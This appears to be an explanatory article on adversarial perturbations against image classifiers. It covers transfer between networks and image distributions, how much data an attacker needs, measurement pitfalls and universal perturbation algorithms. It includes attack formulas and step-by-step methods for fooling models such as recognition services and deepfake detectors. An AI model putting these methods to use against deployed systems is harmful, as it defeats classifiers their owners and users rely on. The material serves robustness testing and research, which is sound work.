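# Adversarial perturbations that transfer between image distributions: what data an attacker needs and what this shows about pretrained networks

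## Adversarial perturbations, pretrained networks and image distributions

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a neural network give a wrong output. People usually notice little or no difference between the altered image and the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the first account of such perturbations and reported that one computed on one network can also mislead another. Researchers have since asked whether perturbations still transfer when the networks differ in design or training data, or when the input images are of a different kind. In the last case, an attacker might work only with paintings while the target network classifies photographs. Whether this works matters to anyone who tests a vision model, because it affects how much protection the owner gets from keeping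 the training images private.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns those numbers into one label from a fixed list. Each of its layers computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, a layer slides small grids of weights called filters across its input and records how well the input matches each filter at each position. A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. In both designs, a feature is an image pattern that some part of the network responds to. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on labelled examples.

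Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what the layers of an eight-layer network respond to. They ran the network's operations backwards from a chosen unit to the pixels, which showed the parts of an image that had activated it. The second layer responded to corners and to places where edges and colours meet, and the third to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Fourth-layer features were closer to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth layer responded to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer unit responded to pictures that seemed to have nothing in common, but the method showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. A feature can apparently help to predict a label without being part of the labelled object.

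First-layer filters are easier to inspect because they act directly on the pixels. According to *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), they always contain oriented edges and, for colour images, pairs of opposing colours, whatever the architecture or training data. This is a survey's generalisation rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right, networks trained on paintings and photographs share at least these kinds of first-layer filters. Higher layers are less orderly. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which synthesised images to activate chosen units of GoogLeNet, shows one unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

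The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which serves as the evidence for that class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. An attacker can therefore change the label of an image classified as "dog" by raising another class's logit above the "dog" logit, without erasing the evidence for "dog".

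### A perturbation as an optimisation problem

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, state the attacker's problem in its usual form. With the perturbation written as δ, it reads:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 first, so the same budget appears as 0.063, and some limit the average change instead of the largest one. A reader therefore has to check the scale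 and the type of limit before comparing two results.

An attacker solves this problem using the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises or falls as that value increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

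A classifier for images of four grey pixels illustrates the step. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 20, and answers "7" if the score is positive and "3" if it is negative. The image is a 7 and the budget is 4. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Change | New value | Contribution before | Contribution after |
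|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.5 | −4 | 116 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 100 | −0.4 | +4 | 104 | −40.0 | −41.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.3 | −4 | 86 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 110 | −0.2 | +4 | 114 | −22.0 | −22.8 |
| Score after subtracting 20 | | | | | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The label changes from "7" to "3". Of the sixteen ways to add or subtract 4 at each of the four pixels, only this one changes the label, which is why random noise of the same size makes a poor attack.

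The total push on the score equals the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels (4 × 0.35 × 4 = 5.6). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than the budget. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 values. On real handwritten 3s and 7s, their linear classifier made errors on 1.6% of images before the step and 99% after it. The budget was 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 out of 255. This is a large change, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white.

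In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step is only an approximation. Attackers usually take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and trim the result back into the budget. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one step misled ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on 49.2% of images, and ten small steps misled it on 99.6%.

### Why a perturbation made on one network can mislead another

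An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the weights and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can still fit the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and then apply it to the network under attack, the victim. If the victim errs too, the perturbation has transferred. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the label the attacker chose, such as "sea lion" for a picture of a pug.

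In the first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They perturbed test digits until a network trained on the first half misclassified every one, with an average change of about 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When they enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed below 3%. Transfer therefore occurred between networks with no training images in common, but the effect was weak until the perturbations were enlarged.

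Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to other kinds of model, again on MNIST. At least 49% of the adversarial digits transferred between deep networks trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, and more than 94% transferred between logistic regressions, which are linear. Digits perturbed to mislead a logistic regression also misled a decision tree 87% of the time, even though a decision tree has no gradient. Deep networks were more robust to perturbations from other kinds of model, with error rates of at most 38%.

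Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from digits, an easy case, to photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They downloaded five large networks and used 100 images that all five classified correctly. After an untargeted attack fitted on one network, each of the other four still classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. Targeted attacks almost never transferred, and a second network gave the chosen label to at most 4% of the images. Fitting targeted attacks on four networks at once raised that to between 11% and 46% on the fifth. The average change was about 23 out of 255 in the single-network attacks and about 30 in the targeted attacks on four networks. Both are well above the budgets now in common use, so these results are not directly comparable with recent ones.

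Transfer also depends on the attack method. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the attack that takes ten small steps misled ResNet-50 almost every time, but it misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5% of images and a vision transformer on 7.5%. The cruder single-step attack did better on both (54.6% and 11.9%), because the longer optimisation fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. The strongest method in the benchmark reached 98.8% and 90.6% by averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image and of the surrogate. A low transfer rate from a weak method is therefore poor evidence that a victim is safe.

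The reason perturbations transfer is less settled. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which two networks compute the same output for every possible input, so every pixel perturbation that works on one works on the other, however different their internal numbers are. Separately trained networks are only approximately alike, and researchers disagree about how they are alike. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that such a classifier learns similar weights from different samples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates the second point with two logistic regressions that have similar weights despite being trained on different subsets of 3s and 7s.

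The linear account is incomplete for large networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to one another, whereas under the linear account they should line up. The boundaries between right and wrong labels did line up, at least in the plane they plotted around one photograph of an anemone fish. These findings are compatible because a direction can be nearly perpendicular to the victim's gradient and still have a small component along it, and over 150,000 pixel values a small component can be enough to change the label.

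A newer explanation is that transfer depends on how networks arrange overlapping features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) note that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as these arrangements became more alike, and similar training data produced similar arrangements. We don't yet know how much of the transfer between full-size networks this explains.

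### Image distributions and borrowed networks

An image distribution describes which images occur in some source and how often. Formally, it is a probability distribution over all possible grids of pixel values, and in practice people use a dataset as a sample from it. Photographs have continuous shading, blur and fine natural texture. Paintings often show the same subjects, but with brushwork instead of natural texture and with colours chosen by the painter. Comics reduce a scene to ink outlines, flat areas of colour and lettering. Chest X-rays are grey, show nearly the same view every time, and have labels that name medical findings instead of objects. Moving from photographs to paintings therefore mostly changes the style, while moving from photographs to X-rays changes the subject, colour and labels. All four kinds of image contain edges and changes in brightness.

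Cross-distribution transfer means that a perturbation succeeds on images from a distribution other than the one it was fitted on, or against a victim model trained on such a distribution. Claims of this kind vary widely in strength. An attacker may optimise the perturbation on paintings (the fitting images) but use a surrogate trained on the same photographs as the victim. The victim's training data then influences the attack through the surrogate's weights. The test is harder if the surrogate was also trained on data from a different distribution than the victim's.

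In most studies the photographs come from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The 2012 training set that Zeiler and Fergus used has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and training on it took them around 12 days on one graphics processor. They then kept the trained layers, replaced only the final classifier, and beat the best published results on two other object collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. A network trained on a large general dataset and reused by others in this way is called a pretrained network. Someone who fine-tunes the network also continues training some or all of the inherited weights on new images.

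This habit saves much labelling and computing, but it also helps the attacker. If the owner of an artwork classifier started from a pretrained network that anyone can download, an attacker can use the same network as the surrogate without having any of the owner's pictures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer. It also warns that an attack may fail to transfer because the surrogate and victim are badly matched, rather than because the victim is robust.

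Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a perturbation generator on paintings and then applied it to ImageNet photographs. The generator is a network that turns any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. In other runs, they trained it on comics or chest X-rays instead.

Such an experiment raises three questions. Does a perturbation found on one kind of image work on another, and how much more effective is it than random noise? How much of the victim's data does the attacker need, if any? What does a successful attack show about the features that separately trained networks share, given that it might also succeed because the networks share training photographs or a pretrained network?

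## Setting up a test: who has which data, and what to measure

These questions can't be answered until the tester states which images and networks the attacker has and how they differ from the victim's. The usual label, "cross-domain", doesn't specify this, because papers use it for different claims. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) applies it to perturbations computed on one task that work against a model trained for another. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey, uses "cross-dataset" for transfer between models trained on different datasets. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transfer to new images from the same dataset ("cross-data") from transfer to new datasets ("cross-domain"), new models and new tasks.

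In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, a generator trained on paintings changed the label that VGG-19 gave to 99.0% of ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10. The surrogate was VGG-16, which was itself trained on ImageNet. With a chest X-ray network as the surrogate, the figure was 47.1%. Under the paper's own definitions, only the X-ray result is a cross-domain attack, and the 99.0% result is an ordinary black-box attack.

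### Four datasets

It helps to list four datasets separately: the images used to fit the perturbation, the surrogate's training data, the victim's training data, and the attacked images, which the victim classifies with the perturbation added.

| Case | Fitting images | Surrogate's training data | Victim's training data | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
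| Paintings, with a photograph-trained surrogate | Paintings | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Paintings, with a surrogate that never saw photographs | Paintings | Chest X-rays only | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Photographs against an unknown task | ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, cars or aircraft | Birds, cars or aircraft |
| Photographs against paintings | ImageNet | ImageNet | Paintings, often after ImageNet | Paintings |
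| Artworks throughout | The attacked artworks | ImageNet, then artworks | Artworks | Artworks |
| Public image-text model | A public photograph collection | Images and captions from the web | The victim's private photographs | Photographs like the victim's |

Comparing two experiments that differ in only one column shows the effect of that column's variable. Published experiments rarely allow such a comparison. The VGG-16 and X-ray surrogates above differ in architecture as well as training data, so the 52-point gap between their results does not measure the effect of training data alone.

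In *A Deep Genetic Programming based Methodology for Art Media Classification*, Olague, Ibarra-Vázquez and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers that recognise the medium of an artwork. They adapted AlexNet, a public pretrained network, to artworks, and computed each perturbation on the same artwork they then attacked, with budgets from 2 to 32. The study therefore belongs in the table's "Artworks throughout" row, though it could be misread as an attack that goes from photographs to paintings. Photographs were used only to train AlexNet's starting weights, so the study provides no evidence about perturbations fitted on photographs.

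### How much of the victim's data the attacker has

An attacker may have, from most to least, the victim's full training set, a small sample of similar images, a large set of similar photographs from another source, unrelated images, only the names of the classes, or nothing.

Most of the literature is about attackers with the best access to data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark of more than 30 attacks in which the attacker knows the victim's training data but not its architecture, weights or preprocessing. They note that recent transfer attacks, with few exceptions, rely on the same data or on a surrogate trained on it. High success rates in these studies are weak evidence of how well an attacker without such data would do.

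In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) allowed the attacker at most 20 images from two classes, including the image under attack. A classifier trained on so few images memorises them and learns little that carries over to other networks. They therefore trained a network to redraw every image of a class as one fixed picture from that class, which requires it to tell the two classes apart. Perturbations made this way, each using ten face images, lowered the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100% to 15.4%. The perturbation budgets in their other tests were large, at about 20 or 25.

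Alecci and colleagues studied an attacker whose photographs are similar to the victim's but come from another source. For each of three two-class tasks, such as cats against dogs, they collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing. They removed paintings, sketches and poor images by hand and kept 10,000 images per set. The attacker and the victim could match or differ in image source, architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. Attacks succeeded noticeably less often when there were mismatches. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reuses the scheme with balanced classes, which leaves four cases, since the dataset and the architecture can each be the same or different. These are usually enough to tell whether an attack failed because of the data or because of the network.

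Unrelated images are even easier to obtain. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes an attacker who uses as few as 1,000 photographs of faces against a classifier of bird species. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who has ImageNet and the public networks trained on it but does not know the victim's task. Whether ImageNet's images are unrelated depends on the victim. ImageNet covers most common kinds of object, so if the victim classifies birds or cars, the attacker already has similar photographs. A victim that classifies house numbers is a better test of unrelated images.

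In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows the names of all the victim's classes and the size of its input images. The surrogate is CLIP, a public model trained to match images with texts, which can classify images by comparing them with the class names. The attacker takes the images for fitting the attack from a public collection. "Class names only" therefore describes what the attacker knows about the victim's data, and the attacker also has CLIP and the public images.

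Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one that needs no data, pretrained network or queries. That attack changes the frequencies in an image, meaning its coarse and fine patterns.

### Surrogates and queries as separate axes

The amount of data an attacker has doesn't adequately describe the attacker, because a surrogate model or permission to query the victim model can substitute for data.

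If the attacker uses a pretrained surrogate, Suya and colleagues judge the quality of the attacker's data by what the surrogate was trained on. This rule is sensible, but it can hide which images were used to fit the attack. Their table lists no query-free attack in which the attacker has plentiful images from a distribution unlike the victim's, a case they call perhaps the most relevant in practice. Yet four years earlier, Naseer and colleagues had trained a generator on about 80,000 paintings. That attack is probably missing from this case because its surrogate was trained on ImageNet, which puts it in the category of complete overlap with the victim's data. A tester can avoid this problem by recording the fitting images and the surrogate's training data separately.

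Queries are test inputs that the attacker sends to the victim before the final attack to learn from its answers. Suya and colleagues sort the answers by how much detail they give: the label alone, scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class. With scores for every class, some attackers find many untargeted perturbations in fewer than 100 queries, using no images besides the one under attack. Targeted attacks that see only the label need 5,000 to 50,000 queries, according to Xu and colleagues. In either case, success shows little about how much training data an attacker needs. The stricter set-up in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is more useful for that question. The attacker has full access to the surrogates but sends the victim no queries while making the perturbation.

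A tester who tries several attacks on the victim and publishes the best is also using the victim, though less visibly. The tester should use a separate network to choose the attack. For example, *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) used one held-out network to select 40 of 512 candidate generators.

| Data the attacker has | Example | Surrogate | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | Li and colleagues | Public ImageNet networks | None |
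| At most 20 similar images | Li, Guo and Chen | Trained on those images | None |
| Similar photographs from another source | Alecci and colleagues | Trained on the attacker's own set | None |
| Unrelated images | *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* | Public networks with other designs and training data | Black-box access |
| ImageNet, with the victim's task unknown | Zhang and colleagues | Public ImageNet networks | None |
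| Class names and a public image set | Xu and colleagues | CLIP | None |
| Nothing | The frequency attack listed by Suya and colleagues | None | None |

The rows differ in more than one column, so a higher success rate in one row does not show that its data were more useful.

### Fooling rate, attack success rate and accuracy

Three measures are common, and each is a share of the attacked images:

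- The fooling rate is the share whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation.
- The attack success rate is the share that gets a wrong label (untargeted) or the attacker's chosen label (targeted).
- The accuracy after attack is the share that still gets the correct label.

The untargeted success rate and the accuracy add up to 100% when computed on the same images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, regardless of the true label. This makes it convenient for paintings, which often have no correct label on the victim's list.

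When the victim is nearly always right on clean images, the measures give similar results. They diverge when it is often wrong, as a photograph classifier tends to be on paintings. In an invented example, the victim correctly classifies 90 of 100 photographs and 30 of 100 paintings. In each set, the perturbation makes it misclassify exactly half of the images it had classified correctly. Among the 10 photographs that were already misclassified, 6 switch to another wrong label. Among the 70 paintings that were already misclassified, 40 switch to another wrong label and 2 become correct by accident.

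| Measure | Photographs | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 45% | 17% |
| Untargeted success rate, all images | 55% | 83% |
| Fooling rate | 51% | 57% |
| Increase in the error rate | 45 points | 13 points |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 50% | 50% |

The attack on paintings has a success rate of 83%, but an attacker who did nothing would already have a rate of 70%, so the attack adds 13 points. Quoting only the 83% or only the 13 points can make the attack seem devastating or feeble. The last row is the fairest comparison between the two sets, although for paintings it rests on only 30 images.

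Researchers differ in how they account for images that a victim misclassifies even without an attack. Li and colleagues used 5,000 photographs that every victim in their benchmark classifies correctly, so every later error is due to the attack. They report accuracy rather than a success rate, which would require a new selection of images whenever someone adds a victim. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on whole test sets, so readers have to subtract it from the clean accuracy to find the attack's effect. Nakka and Alahi give fooling rates for ImageNet victims but accuracy for classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

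Targeted attacks can also appear to succeed before any perturbation is added. If the test set has ten equally large classes and the attacker's target label is "ship", about 10% of the images are ships and may count as successes without any attack. The tester should leave them out. The success rate also depends on whether the target label must be the victim's top prediction or only among its top five. On ImageNet, with "hen" as the target, Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded on an average of 67.1% of images by the first criterion and 95.4% by the second.

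### Controls

Any disturbance can change some labels, so the experimenter should first subtract the effect of random noise with the same budget. Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise changed VGG-19's label for 23.6% of photographs at a budget of 10, 33.8% at 16 and 61.1% at 32. An attack with a fooling rate of 61% would therefore be much stronger than noise at a budget of 10 but no better than noise at 32.

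The noise should also match the attack in average size. Noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 changes a pixel value by only 5 on average, while an optimised perturbation often pushes most values close to the limit. Changing each pixel value by either +10 or −10 at random gives a fairer comparison.

To measure how much the attacker loses by using foreign images, the tester fits a second perturbation on images from the victim's own distribution and changes nothing else. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, Naseer and colleagues' generator fooled the victim on 95.4% of photographs after training on ImageNet and on 87.0% after training on paintings, a drop of about 8 points. When the two networks swapped roles, the rates fell to 52.6% for ImageNet and 47.9% for paintings, while comics did better than either, at 58.2%. Comparison with the ImageNet run shows that most of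 the shortfall in the 47.9% result came from the pair of networks rather than the paintings.

This is also why a surrogate needs testing against another family of architectures. The VGG-16 surrogate that reached 47.9% on ResNet-152 reached 99.0% on VGG-19, which is nearly the same design with three more layers. The VGG-19 result alone would show only transfer between similar architectures. ResNet-152 is also a convolutional network, so the victim models should include a vision transformer as well.

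It is harder to tell whether the surrogate and the victim started from the same checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights. A shared checkpoint is normal in art analysis, where *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes fine-tuning large pretrained networks as the de facto standard. The study measures how much fine-tuning changes a network, using the similarity of its features and the distance between the old and new weights. A tester who has both the surrogate and the victim can use the same measures to look for a shared checkpoint. A chest X-ray surrogate that started from ImageNet weights has also learned from photographs, which changes its place in the table of four datasets.

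A large pool of surrogates may include the victim itself. Huang and colleagues, whose largest pool has 64 networks, count any such case as white-box.

Training images can overlap even when the checkpoints do not. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each of their image sets, and a replication should also check for photographs that both search engines returned. Xu and colleagues removed every ImageNet class from the larger collection they used to fit their ImageNet attack. That separates the fitting images from the victim's data, but CLIP learned from billions of images and captions, which may well include pictures of those classes.

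The cleanest design is to train both networks from scratch on separate data. In a supplementary test, Naseer and colleagues split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes each and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on them. The networks trained on different halves therefore share neither a checkpoint nor any classes. Both halves contain photographs from the same collection, so the design tests a change of classes but not a change of image style.

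### Errors in reading the results

*Sampling error.* A success rate p measured on n images has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 50%, the margin is about 3 points either way with 1,000 images (the number Wang and colleagues use), 1.4 points with 5,000, and 0.4 points with 50,000 (the size of the ImageNet validation set). Xu and colleagues tested online services with 100 images because they had to submit each one by hand. Their highest success rate there, 84%, has a margin of about 7 points.

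Comparing two attacks on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails affect the difference in their success rates. Suppose one attack succeeds on 520 of 1,000 images and the other on 490. If there are 100 images on which only one attack succeeds, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points and is probably real. If there are 400, the margin is about 4 points and the difference may be due to chance.

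A rate measured on one victim network, even with 50,000 photographs, is precise only for that network. Estimating how the rate varies between victims requires testing more of them. Nakka and Alahi tested 41 and report that earlier studies of such generators used fewer than five. The rate also varies between the attacker's training runs, so Zhang and colleagues also report the spread over several runs.

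A tester who tries several perturbations on each image and counts the image as fooled if any of them works can report a much higher success rate than any single perturbation achieves. For example, if each of 40 perturbations changes an image's label 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that all 40 fail is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the reported rate is 87%.

Repeated tries on an image are not independent, because when one perturbation fails, the next tends to fail too. Nakka and Alahi's fooling rate on transformers rose from 25.0% with one try to 53.5% with 40, whereas independent tries would have given almost 100%. The cumulative rate is a fair measure if the attacker can submit 40 versions of an image and needs only one to fool the network. In that case, the tester should also test random noise with 40 tries and report the single-try rate next to the cumulative one.

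Li and colleagues use a perturbation budget of 8, Zhang and colleagues 10, Huang and colleagues 12, and Xu and colleagues 32 by default. These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack of Xu and colleagues succeeded on 96.3% of images at a budget of 32, 92.9% at 24 and 71.1% at 16. Another attack that succeeded on 80% at a budget of 16 would look weaker if compared with the 96.3% figure, even though it would beat the 71.1% achieved at the same budget.

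A perturbation's effect on a score grows with the number of pixels, so the same limit on the change to each colour value can allow a stronger attack on a larger image. Zhang and colleagues' test sets range from 32 by 32 pixels (about 3,000 colour values per image) to 448 by 448 (about 600,000). If every value changes by 10, the total length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares) is about 550 for the small image and 7,800 for the large one. Comparing attacks within one dataset is therefore safer than comparing one attack's results across datasets.

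Resizing can also weaken a perturbation. Shrinking an image from 224 to 32 pixels a side by averaging turns each block of 49 pixels into one. If a fine checkerboard pattern raises 25 of those pixels by 10 and lowers the other 24 by 10, the averaged pixel changes by only about 0.2. Many victims resize or crop their inputs, but Li and colleagues found that earlier evaluations often skipped this step. Skipping it makes victims look more vulnerable than they are in use, though the difference was small for one attack they tested, where the victims' average accuracy was 86.2% without the usual preprocessing and 87.8% with it. The tester should therefore save the attacked image at its normal size and let the victim's own software prepare it.

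## One perturbation for all images: how many images the attacker needs, and of what kind

An attacker who fits a separate perturbation to each image needs hardly any data beyond the image under attack. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network when added to most images. The attacker fits it on some images and then adds it to others, so experimenters can vary the number and kind of fitting images and measure the effect. Most of the experiments below use the same network as surrogate and victim and give the attacker its weights, so they test how much the images matter when the attacker already has everything else.

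### Building one pattern from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea and the first algorithm. They look for a pattern v that meets two conditions:

|vᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, and label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a share r of all images x

The algorithm builds v up gradually:

1. Set v to zero and choose the share r.
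2. Take the next fitting image x and add v to it. If the network's label has already changed, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, compute the smallest extra change Δv that gives x + v a different label.
4. Add Δv to v and trim every value back to between −ε and ε.
5. After going through all the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it exceeds r, and otherwise start again at step 2.

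Step 3 uses DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the boundaries between labels as flat near the image and steps towards the closest one. The algorithm only compares the network's own predictions, so the fitting images don't need correct labels.

Trimming is one reason a single pass is rarely enough. Suppose v already adds 8 to some colour value, the next image needs another 5 there, and the budget is 10. The algorithm can add only 2 of the 5, so the image may keep its label. Changes made for later images can also undo the effect on earlier ones.

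Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted patterns on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with a budget of 10. On the 50,000 validation images, the patterns fooled six convolutional networks at rates from 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F, a small early network). The rates on the fitting images were within 2 percentage points of these, so the patterns had barely overfitted. In a separate comparison on CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random pattern with the same root-mean-square change, about 5 per colour value, changed 10%.

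### The data curve

With 500 fitting images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images, and with 10,000 it fooled the network on 78.9%. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) ran the same algorithm on three networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 images, and the fooling rate rose at every step.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the shape of the boundaries between labels to explain how an attacker can learn something from 500 images about the many classes they leave out. For each of a large set of images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes CaffeNet's label, which points straight at the nearest boundary. Using singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best account for a set of vectors, they found that most of these perturbations lie close to a small number of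 directions. If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions instead, no single pattern could do much better than noise. A random mixture of the top 100 directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random pattern. An attacker therefore needs enough images to find these shared directions, but not examples of every class.

A method that searches for such directions more directly needs even fewer images. Khrulkov and Oseledets take a hidden layer of the network and compute which pixel pattern of a given size changes that layer's output the most. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that with 64 images, this method reached fooling rates on ImageNet of 60.0% for VGG-19 and 52.0% for VGG-16. The original algorithm reached 78% on both networks, but it used 10,000 images, more than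 a hundred times as many.

### Photographs from another collection

All of these fitting images came from the victim's own training distribution. Mopuri and Garg ran the original algorithm on ImageNet-trained networks but fitted the patterns on Places-205, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. With Places-205 images instead of ImageNet images, the fooling rate fell from 93.3% to 73.1% on CaffeNet and from 78.9% to 28.2% on GoogLeNet. Mopuri and Garg concluded that perturbations fitted on images depend strongly on the victim's dataset.

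Three years later, a different algorithm gave almost the opposite result. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fitted targeted universal perturbations, which push every image towards one chosen label. (*Beyond ImageNet Attack* is by a different group, whose first author is also called Zhang.) An analysis of logits had suggested that a network responds to a universal perturbation as the main content of the picture and to the photograph as background noise. If so, an attacker should be able to fit the perturbation on almost any photographs.

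Their algorithm works like ordinary network training, except that it adjusts the pattern instead of the weights. At each of 1,000 steps, it draws 32 proxy images, adds v to all of them, averages the gradients of the loss, updates v and scales it back to the budget of 10. The loss for one image is:

max( largest zᵢ(x + v) for i ≠ t, minus zₜ(x + v), −κ )

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, t is the target class and κ is a margin. The loss falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit leads by κ. Images on which the pattern already works well therefore stop influencing it. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues let the gradient act only on the target's logit, so the pattern is trained to add evidence for the target but not to remove evidence for other classes. With "sea lion" as the target, this change raised the targeted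 success rate on VGG-16 from 80.3% to 82.8% but lowered it on AlexNet from 57.6% to 49.4%.

The correct label of the proxy image appears nowhere in this loss, so the attacker can use photographs of things that are not on the victim's list of classes. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet with three proxy collections: COCO and VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes. They averaged the results over eight target classes. On GoogLeNet, the four collections gave nearly the same results:

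| Fitting images | Untargeted rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| COCO | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| VOC | 76.7% | 58.9% |
| Places365 | 76.4% | 60.0% |

The choice of target class mattered far more than the choice of image collection. On VGG-19, for instance, the targeted success rate with Places365 was 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between targets. Plain white images and Gaussian noise both gave worse results as backgrounds than photographs did, so the background probably has to activate the network's features roughly as a real picture does.

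So using scene photographs lowers the attack's success on GoogLeNet by about 50 points with the original algorithm and about 1 point with the newer one. The tests also differ in the aim of the attack and the version of Places, among other things, but the contrast is too large to attribute to the photographs alone. A plausible explanation is that an ImageNet network often has low confidence in its labels for scene photographs, so a tiny change can alter them. The original algorithm makes only the smallest change necessary and stops when enough labels have changed, which would leave it with a weak pattern. The newer loss keeps raising the target class's score until it leads by the full margin.

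Zhang and colleagues say that the proxy method requires the original training data for untargeted attacks, because the untargeted loss lowers the logit of the image's correct class. This limitation is specific to that loss. According to the 2021 survey, the same group later replaced it with a loss based on cosine similarity, which needs no correct labels, and used it with artificial jigsaw patterns instead of photographs.

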